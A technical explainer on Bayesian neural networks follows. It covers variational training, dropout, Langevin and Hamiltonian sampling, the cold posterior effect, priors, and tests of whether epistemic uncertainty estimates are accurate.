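If the loss is quadratic with curvature $a$, the gradient is a constant plus $a(w-\mu)$, so the average of $\hat h$ over draws is exactly $a$. A single estimate is noisy and can be negative, so IVON keeps a running average $h$ and adds a correction that keeps it positive. The pseudo-code in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) then sets the width of each Gaussian to

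$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ the strength of weight decay. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.0001$, a weight that doesn't affect the loss has a standard deviation of 0.45, and one with a curvature of 0.1 has 0.014.

Earlier optimisers of this kind used a computationally intensive curvature estimate for each example, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026). *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares IVON line by line with Adam, a standard optimiser that uses squared gradients where IVON uses $\hat h$, and reports nearly equal running times. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained the language model GPT-2 and ResNet image classifiers from scratch. IVON matched or beat Adam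 and gave better predictive uncertainty. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports about 1% extra computation, but warns that some settings need careful tuning.

These results show that variational training can work for large networks, contrary to previous belief. But IVON still uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, so it doesn't remove the errors in the two-weight model.

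### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability $p$ at every step and divides the remaining outputs by $1-p$ to keep each output's expected value the same. Practitioners normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 50 times with different units missing, and use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training.

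In Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation of dropout, each random pattern of missing units is a different setting of the weights, with some of them at zero. The patterns therefore define a distribution $q(w)$, and training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises a lower bound for it. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes this interpretation as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. It also cites the objection that a related method, variational dropout, uses an improper prior, meaning that the prior doesn't integrate to one, and that the resulting posterior can therefore be invalid too.

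A more practical objection is that the spread depends on the dropout rate rather than the amount of data. Suppose dropout removes each input of the two-weight model at random during training at $(1,1)$, with labels that average 2. Averaged over the random patterns, and leaving out a constant for label noise, the loss per example is

$$(w_1+w_2-2)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The best weights are the same for one example as for a million, and so is the spread of the predictions.

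| Method | Standard deviation at $(1,1)$ | Standard deviation at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, $p=0.1$, any number of examples | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, $p=0.5$, any number of examples | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Exact posterior, 1 example | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Exact posterior, 100 examples | 0.01 | 1.41 |

Dropout also fails to distinguish the input that the data determine from the one they don't. In a deep network, the spread does vary between inputs, because they activate different units, and training can reduce it by distributing the computation across more units. But a value of $p$ set by hand still has a large influence on the size of the reported uncertainty. Fitting $p$ by maximising the lower bound helps, because the data term grows with the number of examples and favours a lower rate.

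### Langevin dynamics

A sampler needs only the gradient of the log posterior, which is easy to compute even though the posterior's normalising constant is not. Write $U(w)$ for the negative log posterior, which is the penalised loss summed over the training examples. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to each step of gradient descent:

$$w\leftarrow w-h\,\nabla U(w)+\sqrt{2h}\;\xi$$

With very small steps, the weights eventually visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, so each step takes about as long as one of ordinary training.

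The step size $h$ involves a trade-off. If $U$ has curvature $A$ in some direction, the posterior variance there is $1/A$, but even with exact gradients the sampler settles at

$$\frac{1}{A\,(1-hA/2)}$$

In the two-weight model, the curvature is 201 in the direction that the example determines and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.001, the variance in the first direction is 11% too large, and samples in the second direction depend on the starting point for about 1,000 steps. Smaller steps reduce the error but slow the sampler, and mini-batch noise adds a separate error. Some theorems guarantee that such samplers converge, but *From Global to Local* (2025) finds that their assumptions often don't fit neural networks, whose minima are flat in many directions.

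### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves and then corrects for the error in them. Klein explains it by analogy with physics, where the negative log posterior acts as the potential energy of a moving particle. With $f(w)$ for the log posterior up to a constant, one iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a momentum $m$ at random, with one standard Gaussian number per weight.
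2. Follow the motion for many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each consists of $m\leftarrow m+\tfrac\Delta2\nabla f(w)$, then $w\leftarrow w+\Delta m$, then the first update again.
3. Accept the end point $(w',m')$ with the probability below. Otherwise stay at $w$ and count it as a sample again.

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big(f(w')-\tfrac12\lVert m'\rVert^2-f(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2\big)\Big\}$$

Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so the sampler would accept every move. Finite steps change the energy slightly. A rise of 0.5 lowers the acceptance probability to 61%, and a rise of 3 lowers it to 5%. Accepting or rejecting moves in this way removes the step-size error that remains in Langevin dynamics, so a sufficiently long run gives samples from the true posterior. But every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set.

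In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used HMC to find out how a Bayesian neural network behaves when inference is as accurate as possible. They ran it on 512 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips. The networks were a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs and a text model that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

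They set the total length of each move to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation. For a Gaussian with that standard deviation, a move of this length gives a sample independent of the last one. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample required 70,248 passes through the CIFAR-10 data and took about an hour. Larger steps would have saved time, but a step size of $10^{-4}$ cut the average acceptance rate from 72% to 22%.

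On CIFAR-10 they ran three separate chains from different starting points, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. This took about 61 million passes through the data in total, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. They compared the methods on ordinary test photographs and on copies with noise, blur and other corruptions. In the table, agreement is the share of test photographs on which a method's top class matches HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities.

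| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

The agreement figures in the HMC row compare one chain with the other two. HMC had the highest accuracy and the best log-likelihood of the main methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. Calibration error, however, was similar for every method except the single network, which had the highest. Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field variational inference did, and about as close as SGLD.

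Individual HMC samples often gave wrong predictions with high confidence. On some photographs, the probability of the correct class varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between samples, but the average over samples was well calibrated. HMC also separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers slightly better than the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853. A specialised method based on distances between features reached 0.991.

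### Worse predictions under shift

On corrupted photographs, HMC was six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a single network. Izmailov and colleagues point out that each HMC sample fits the training data less well than a network trained by gradient descent. Averaging makes up for this on familiar photographs, but not on corrupted ones. They reproduced the problem with a small digit classifier. Under heavy noise, a conventionally trained network correctly classified nearly 60% of digits, while a single HMC sample correctly classified about 20%. Concentrating the posterior around its most probable weights eliminated this difference.

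The two-weight model suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the correct answer depends only on $w_1+w_2$, and a corruption changes the input in the direction $(1,-1)$, which never varied in training. Weight decay makes $w_1-w_2$ zero, so the corruption doesn't change the MAP prediction. Each posterior sample has a random value of $w_1-w_2$, so the corruption changes its prediction by a random amount. These changes cancel in the average in a linear model, but they may not in a deep network.

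Sharma and colleagues found similar behaviour on small regression tasks, where they held out the points in the middle tenth of one feature's values and tested on them. As they sampled more of the weights, predictions in this gap first improved and then got worse. Bayesian inference should produce high uncertainty in regions without data, but that doesn't make its predictions there accurate.

### Did the chains converge?

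No test can prove that a sampler has found all the important regions of a posterior. A common check, $\hat R$, compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within each chain. If every chain explores the same distribution, the ratio is close to 1. In the 2021 study, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. $\hat R$ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not explored the same settings of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues argue that agreement between predictions matters more, because different weights can represent the same function.

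Sharma and colleagues reanalysed the published samples on corrupted photographs, where differences between chains might be easier to see. All three chains chose the same class on 90% of the ordinary test photographs but on fewer than 60% for some corruptions. To check whether the disagreement came from the limited number of samples, they resampled one chain at random several times, and the resampled versions agreed on more than 94% of the photographs in every case. Accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, and one chain was less accurate than the other two on every corruption. They conclude that no single chain had explored the full posterior and that a fourth chain would probably have found something new.

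The original check used familiar photographs, so the two analyses are compatible. Averaged over all corruptions, HMC's accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between runs, so the six-point gap to the ensemble is unlikely to come from one unusual chain. But if the chains missed important parts of the exact posterior, the study can't establish how that posterior would behave under shift.

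A good value of $\hat R$ doesn't prove that the chains have converged. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), four chains of one sampler had $\hat R$ values of at most 1.04, but their samples contained only as much information as 70 to 170 independent samples. The paper therefore doesn't claim full convergence, and notes that chains can predict well without it.

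### Sampling at lower cost

Newer samplers need much less computation. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that once ordinary training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes about as long as that training did. They collect examples with 11 million to 218 million sampled weights. On a small regression task, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train.

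Such samplers usually omit the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and Rügamer say that this step rejects too many moves in large networks, and that poor starting points and too few samples cause larger errors than the finite step size does. They recommend running many chains in parallel because a single chain explores slowly. They also list two unsolved problems, which are how to store the samples and how to compress them into something fast enough for prediction. Their article argues for sampling, and the comparisons show that the predictions are good, not that the posteriors are accurate.

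### The cold posterior dispute

If a Bayesian model is correct, no other weighting of the same networks should predict better on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that neural networks seemed to violate this. They sampled from

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

where $T=1$ is the ordinary posterior and a lower temperature concentrates it around its peaks. Setting $T=0.1$ has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. This temperature is different from the one in temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a trained network.

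With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) predicted worse than a single trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy and NLL, and $T=0.0001$ still did better than $T=1$. With a text model on film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They found that earlier papers had often lowered the temperature or reduced the weight of the KL term, in one case through a programming mistake.

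They first suspected their sampler, a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum. It passed their diagnostic tests, and on small networks with artificial data it agreed closely with HMC. That data came from the prior and model, so $T=1$ should have been best, and it was. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect on the real data.

Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the CIFAR-10 result to data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without augmentation, and with two ways of normalising activations.

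| Network | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Without augmentation, the lower temperature made predictions worse. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) credits Kapoor and colleagues with an explanation of why augmentation matters. If training averages the loss over ten versions of a photograph, each version counts as a tenth of an example. The likelihood is then too weak and the network underfits, which a lower temperature corrects. The right amount of correction is unclear, because ten versions of one photograph contain more information than one but less than ten separate photographs.

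Switching augmentation off is unattractive. An ordinary ResNet-20 trained with augmentation reached 92.2% accuracy in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, more than the 89.6% that HMC reached without it, although the networks and training sets differed slightly.

Data augmentation can't explain Wenzel and colleagues' result on film reviews, because they didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same task and found that $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. When they ran the original paper's code with its default settings, they also got much better results at $T=1$ than that paper reported. This suggests that the sampler or its settings caused the original result on film reviews.

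Another explanation is Aitchison's theory of data curation, which Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. Suppose a photograph enters the data set only if $S$ people independently give it the same label. If, under the model, each person chooses that label with probability $p$, all of them choose it with probability $p^S$. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the power $S$, which corresponds to a temperature of about $1/S$. Noci and colleagues could produce the effect by imposing such a rule artificially, but they didn't find it in a real curated data set.

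The effect can occur even when inference is exact. Noci and colleagues cite a demonstration with Gaussian processes, whose posterior has an exact formula. A low temperature helped there because the model overestimated the noise. For example, if a regression model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 0.1, raising the likelihood to the power 100 gives the correct noise level.

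*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) generalises this. A wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if it makes the posterior underfit. Zhang also argues that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. For a classifier, the probabilities raised to the power $1/T$ no longer add up to one, which is why Wenzel and colleagues objected to them. But dividing them by their sum gives valid probabilities, and the sum can become part of the prior because it doesn't depend on the observed label. With two classes and $T=0.5$, the sum is 0.50 for a network that gives one class 50% and 0.98 for a network that gives one class 99%. A low temperature therefore acts partly like a prior belief that the labels are predictable.

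### Choosing a prior

The usual prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero. This is convenient, but nobody has direct beliefs about individual weights, so the prior should be judged by the functions it favours. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from a Gaussian prior with unit variance and found that each network gave high probability to a few classes, which stayed the same for nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs. Few people would expect a classifier to behave this way before seeing data. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect.

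Noci and colleagues tested whether the prior contributes to the cold posterior effect by training on random subsets of the data. The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples but the log prior doesn't, so a bad prior should do more harm when data are scarce. Under Aitchison's theory, the best temperature should be the same for every subset. Marek and colleagues report that in this test the effect became stronger as the data set shrank. This supports the prior as a cause, and it matters most for networks with many more weights than examples.

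Izmailov and colleagues found predictions much less sensitive to the prior. A very small prior variance hurt performance, but a wide range of larger ones worked well, and every variance they tried did better than ordinary training. On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows larger weights. They conclude that architecture matters more than the distribution of the weights. These tests used large training sets without augmentation, so they don't contradict the results on small subsets.

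Marek and colleagues suggest choosing a prior over predictions instead. In their experiments, the variance of a Gaussian prior determined how confident networks were before training but had almost no effect afterwards. They therefore tried a Dirichlet prior that favours confident predictions on the training inputs. Its density grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero, which makes the posterior over the weights invalid. They fixed this by capping the density, and with the capped prior, the posterior at $T=1$ nearly matched a cold posterior.

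### Choosing a temperature

The original observation still holds for common training methods, but most later work attributes the effect to the model or the approximation rather than to Bayesian averaging itself. Noci and colleagues produced it with augmentation, artificial curation and a bad prior, each on its own, and expect no single remedy. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* cites evidence that the effect persists in some architectures without augmentation. The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures went with better scores when Bayesian networks learned to play simple video games.

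In variational inference, the approximation can cause the effect even if the prior and likelihood are right. Odgers and colleagues show that lowering the temperature offsets the approximation's excess variance near the training data. In the two-weight model, the mean-field approximation matches the exact variance at $(1,1)$ when the temperature is about 0.5, but matching it at $(1,-1)$ takes a temperature of 101.

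Choosing the temperature by its score on validation data that resemble the training data therefore risks understating uncertainty on other inputs. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the temperature multiplies every posterior variance by the same factor. A temperature of 0.01 reduces the exact standard deviation at $(1,-1)$ from 1.41 to 0.14, although the data contain no more information about that prediction.

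## Test whether the uncertainty tracks what the model knows

We know that mean-field inference and dropout misjudge the uncertainty in the two-weight model only because its exact posterior has a formula. Nobody has the exact posterior for a real network, and data sets don't include the correct uncertainty. A photograph labeled "cat" has no second label for how unsure a model should be after seeing 50,000 other photographs. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that this lack of ground truth affects every uncertainty method for language models. Researchers usually check instead whether uncertain answers are wrong more often, but this mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because a model also makes mistakes when the outcome is random and there is nothing left to learn.

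A model's actual error on one input doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the coin happens to be fair, this prediction has no error, but the person was still right to be unsure. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the error to expect, so a test needs many inputs or many problems of the same kind. An analyst can run five:

1. Train on growing subsets of the data and check that the estimate falls.
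2. Withhold part of the data, or bring in novel inputs, and check that the estimate is higher there.
3. Compare the estimate with a reference, such as a simulated problem with a known answer.
4. Score predictions of several labels at once.
5. Check that the epistemic estimate doesn't just repeat the aleatoric one.

A method can pass any one of these for the wrong reason.

### Does it fall as data are added?

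The analyst trains the same network on increasing fractions of the data, such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and averages its epistemic uncertainty $U$ over a fixed test set after each run. If $U$ follows a power law in the number of training examples, $U\propto N^{\gamma}$, its plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope $\gamma$. When the data determine all the weights, the slope should in theory be −1, so doubling the data halves the uncertainty. In the two-weight model, the variance at $(1,1)$ falls at this rate as examples are added there, but the variance at $(1,-1)$ never falls. A flat line can therefore be correct if the new data carry no information about the test inputs.

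Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, ran this test on image classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and samplers that treat only the first layers as uncertain. The epistemic estimate usually followed a power law in the number of training examples, on both familiar and corrupted photographs, but the exponent depended on the method, the architecture and the training settings. On CIFAR-100, the estimate fell fastest for deep ensembles, according to a poster by Rosso and colleagues. These differences matter to anyone who uses the size of the estimate. If two methods agree at 1,000 examples but have exponents of −0.5 and −1, their estimates differ by a factor of ten at 100,000 examples, so at least one estimate is wrong.

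In two settings the estimate didn't fall at all. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 by training small added weight matrices (LoRA) and applied a Laplace approximation to those weights. The uncertainty stayed flat for every subset of the fine-tuning data. They suggest that the fine-tuning set hardly mattered because pretraining had used so much data. This may be right, but an estimate that doesn't respond to data at all would also stay flat.

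The other exception is more serious. When they trained ResNets with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights in flat regions of the loss, the dropout estimate rose as data were added. They hypothesise that flatter regions contain a wider variety of functions. Adding photographs presumably didn't reduce what the networks had learned, so the optimiser must have contributed to the estimate.

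The aleatoric estimate deserves a line on the same plot. True aleatoric uncertainty doesn't depend on the size of the training set, yet in many of these experiments the estimate of it fell too. Growing confidence can lower both estimates at once. For two classes, Rosso and colleagues derive how a small variance $v$ in the logit carries over to the probability $p$, and the disagreement follows from it:

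$$\mathrm{Var}[p]\approx\big(p(1-p)\big)^2v,\qquad I(y;w)\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v\ \text{ nats}$$

If more data raises a typical confidence from 80% to 95%, disagreement falls by a factor of 3.4 even if the members' logits differ as much as before. Plotting the variance of the logits as well would show whether this had happened.

On a toy problem with two classes, Rosso and colleagues also fitted a power law to HMC uncertainty estimates from up to a few thousand training examples, and it predicted the estimates for up to a million. This extrapolation predicts the method's estimates, which may differ from the model's true error. The test is also easy to pass, since a program that reports $1/N$ for every input, given $N$ training examples, passes it perfectly.

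### Is it high where data are missing?

That program fails once the test compares inputs. In the most direct version, the analyst removes one region of the data, such as a range of ages or a single hospital, trains the model without it and measures the uncertainty there. She then puts the region back and retrains. Uncertainty should drop in that region and change much less elsewhere. Because she has labels for the withheld inputs, she can also check whether the errors were larger there.

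Most published tests use novel inputs instead, and measure by AUROC how well the uncertainty separates them from familiar ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 methods on an even mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and mildly corrupted copies, which lowered accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the clusters of the training classes, detected the corrupted copies best. It was also the only method trained on corruptions of exactly this severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. DDU, which also uses feature density, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

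The benchmark tested up to fourteen ways of turning each method's predictions into an uncertainty score and kept the best one. Disagreement among members was often not the best score. The shallow ensemble was otherwise the strongest of the methods that produce several predictions, but it did no better than an ordinary network when scored by disagreement.

A good AUROC shows that the score responds to something that distinguishes the two sets of images, but this may be novelty rather than ignorance. An input far from the training data can have a more certain prediction than one nearby. In the two-weight model with one example at $(1,1)$, the input $(5,5)$ is 5.7 units from the example and $(1,-1)$ is only 2 units away. But the data determine the prediction at $(5,5)$ fairly well, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and leave the prediction at $(1,-1)$ open, with a standard deviation of 1.41.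 A score based on distance would wrongly rate $(5,5)$ as the more uncertain of the two.

### Does it match a reference?

For small networks, a long HMC run can serve as the reference, as in the study by Izmailov and colleagues. If a method that needs less compute matches the HMC results, it approximates the posterior for that prior and architecture, to the extent that HMC has explored it. The match doesn't show that the prior was sensible.

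Retraining on fresh data provides another reference. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, split 1.2 million records of New York taxi trips into 100 parts and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The variance over all 500 predictions measures how much a prediction depends on the network's training data and random seed. They then ran each uncertainty method for the same task on a single training set the size of one part.

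| Source of the estimate | Average epistemic variance |
|---|---|
| Reference, data and seeds | 0.0129 |
| Reference, seeds only | 0.0096 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.0055 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0083 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0106 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.0137 |
| HMC | 0.1148 |

The deep ensemble came close to the part of the total due to seeds but missed the part due to data, as expected when all members share a training set. Laplace came nearest to the total, but its prior and noise level were fixed in advance, so the match may be partly luck. The HMC result probably reflects a poor run, with only 70 samples. Even when a method matches on average, its estimates for individual trips can be wrong.

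This reference can also miss uncertainty, because it measures how much the results of a training procedure vary. If every network in the two-weight model starts with weights $(0,0)$ and trains on new measurements at input $(1,1)$, all of them predict 0 at $(1,-1)$. The reference variance there is zero, even though the measurements don't determine the answer.

A simulated problem avoids this because the analyst knows the true distribution. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, built one from photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. For each class they trained a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into images through reversible steps. Reversibility makes it possible to compute the exact density $p(x\mid y)$ of any image, and Bayes' rule then gives the true probability of each class. They generated new images from the flows, trained classifiers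 on them and split the loss exactly. With $p$ for the true class probabilities and $q$ for the network's,

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb E_x\big[H(p)\big]+\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The first term is aleatoric and came to 0.012 nats. The second is the network's actual epistemic error.

| Training images | ResNet-18, epistemic error (nats) | Vision Transformer, epistemic error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
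| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 |

With 400 times as much data, the ResNet's error fell by a factor of six, far less than a $1/N$ law would give. The transformer, which had no pretraining, hardly improved, so an uncertainty estimate that barely changed would have been correct for it. The first test can therefore mislead if applied too mechanically.

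An analyst can also compare a method's estimate with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ for each image. The result applies to the simulated images, which contain little ambiguity, since a perfect classifier would get 99.8% of them right. They are therefore a weak test of whether a method separates noise in the data from the model's lack of knowledge.

### Are joint predictions right?

The two people who give a coin a probability of one half, one because she knows it is fair and the other because he knows nothing about it, disagree as soon as someone asks about two tosses. For the fair coin, two heads have a probability of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. For the unknown coin, with all biases $\theta$ equally likely, it is

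$$\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta=\tfrac13$$

The first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, so the probability of a second head rises to $\tfrac13\div\tfrac12=\tfrac23$. The two answers differ by the variance of the bias, $\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$. Joint predictions therefore contain epistemic uncertainty that single predictions do not show, and we can score joint predictions against real labels.

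For an ensemble, the joint probability of several labels is an average of products:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_m\prod_{i=1}^{\tau}p_m(y_i\mid x_i)$$

If one ensemble member assigns heads a probability of 0.9 and another assigns 0.1, the ensemble's probability of heads on both of two tosses is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. Averaging the members' probabilities before multiplying would give 0.25 and lose the information that the members disagree.

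Testing on longer sequences better distinguishes the two people's predictions. Suppose someone draws many coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both people have the same expected log loss on one toss, 0.693. On ten tosses of the same coin, the expected loss is 6.93 for the person who assumes the coin is fair and 5.85 for the person who admits ignorance. The test must use many coins because a lucky guess at a single coin's bias could beat both people.

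*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to classification problems generated by randomly drawn neural networks. Each method trains on data from one problem at a time. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single labels accurately but did poorly on joint predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same pattern with sets of ten labels. After tuning, most methods were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network on single labels but differed clearly on joint ones. Joint prediction quality also correlated strongly with performance in decision problems, where a program chooses actions and learns from the results.

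*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ensembles needed a fixed random function added to each member to do well when data were scarce. The correction to deep ensembles by He and colleagues adds randomness in a similar way, for a theoretical reason.

The test is informative only when the inputs are related. Tossing two different unknown coins once each gives a probability of $\tfrac14$ for two heads, the same as for fair coins, and two photographs picked at random may be almost as unrelated. An analyst with real data should therefore group similar inputs, such as several scans from one machine. Whether success on the testbed carries over to a real problem also depends on how closely that problem resembles data generated by a random network, although Osband and colleagues found their results robust across a wide range of such generators.

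### Does it separate from aleatoric uncertainty?

If the epistemic estimate rises and falls with the aleatoric one, a user can't tell which inputs need more data and which are ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over them. For each image, they computed the two terms of the entropy split, average member entropy (aleatoric) and member disagreement (epistemic). On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two terms ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

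Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous pictures than clear ones and a network is therefore trained on fewer of them. To see how much this explains, the researchers used a version of the data set with labels from several people per image, and took the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation between this entropy and the models' epistemic estimates, which came from a different decomposition, was at most 0.45. The researchers attribute the higher correlations to a failing of the decomposition formulas.

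Another source is the mathematics of mutual information. Suppose the members' logits differ by the same amount on every input. By the approximation above, disagreement is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 50%, as does the entropy of a single prediction. With two classes, the two estimates would rank all inputs identically. This ranking is appropriate for estimating how much log loss would fall with better knowledge, because a given logit error adds more loss near 50% than near 95%. But it makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, and the spread of the logits may work better for that purpose.

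Low correlation between the two estimates is necessary for a clean separation but doesn't prove one, since a random number has no correlation with anything. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore also checked each kind of estimate against its own target. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels. The Mahalanobis score had almost none, as an epistemic estimate should. Its correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. The researchers consider pairing specialised scores in this way more promising than deriving both estimates from one distribution. The approach still needs testing, because the Mahalanobis score's advantage faded quickly with stronger corruption.

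### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the split must fail for a deeper reason. For a prediction of a number, let $f(x)$ be the true mean, $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise variance and $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of a network trained on a random data set from a random start. The expected squared error at $x$ has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-\mathbb E[\hat f(x)]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

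The last two are both epistemic, because better knowledge would remove them. Disagreement among the networks can measure only the last. All the networks share the bias, so comparing them never reveals it.

The bias doesn't disappear from the output. The errors from which a network learns its own variance $\hat\sigma^2$ include the distance to the true curve:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\sigma^2(x)\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

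So the aleatoric estimate absorbs the bias, and ignorance appears as noise.

Their synthetic example makes this visible. The data follow

$$y=\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big)+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon]=x^4$$

with $x$ between 0 and 1. To the left of 0.4 the curve swings up and down more than seven times with almost no noise. To the right it is smooth and the noise is large. The inputs cluster on the right, so a training set of 100 has only about 18 points on the left, fewer than three per swing.

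Regularisation, including early stopping, favours smooth functions, and the trained networks pass through the middle of the swings. If a network predicts 0 across such a stretch, its mean squared error is about 0.5, the average of a squared sine wave. Its estimated noise variance is also near 0.5, although the true value at $x=0.1$ is 0.0001. Every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, so their disagreement is close to zero. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern with an ensemble of ten networks. The aleatoric estimate was large on the left, where there is almost no noise, and disagreement was low where the prediction was plainly wrong.

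More data didn't fix this. As the number of examples rose from 100 to 500, the ensemble's average epistemic variance fell from 0.007 to 0.004 (standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.06), while its average bias fell from 0.15 to 0.10. The ensemble passes the first test, but its epistemic standard deviation is still smaller than its bias, which the uncertainty estimate leaves out.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that neural networks are flexible enough to make this kind of error small, but a network that can represent the steep curve may still not learn it, because training on limited data needs regularisation. The total variance on the left is still about right, so a prediction interval for a new measurement would be reasonable. But someone using disagreement to choose where to collect data would avoid the region where new points would help most.

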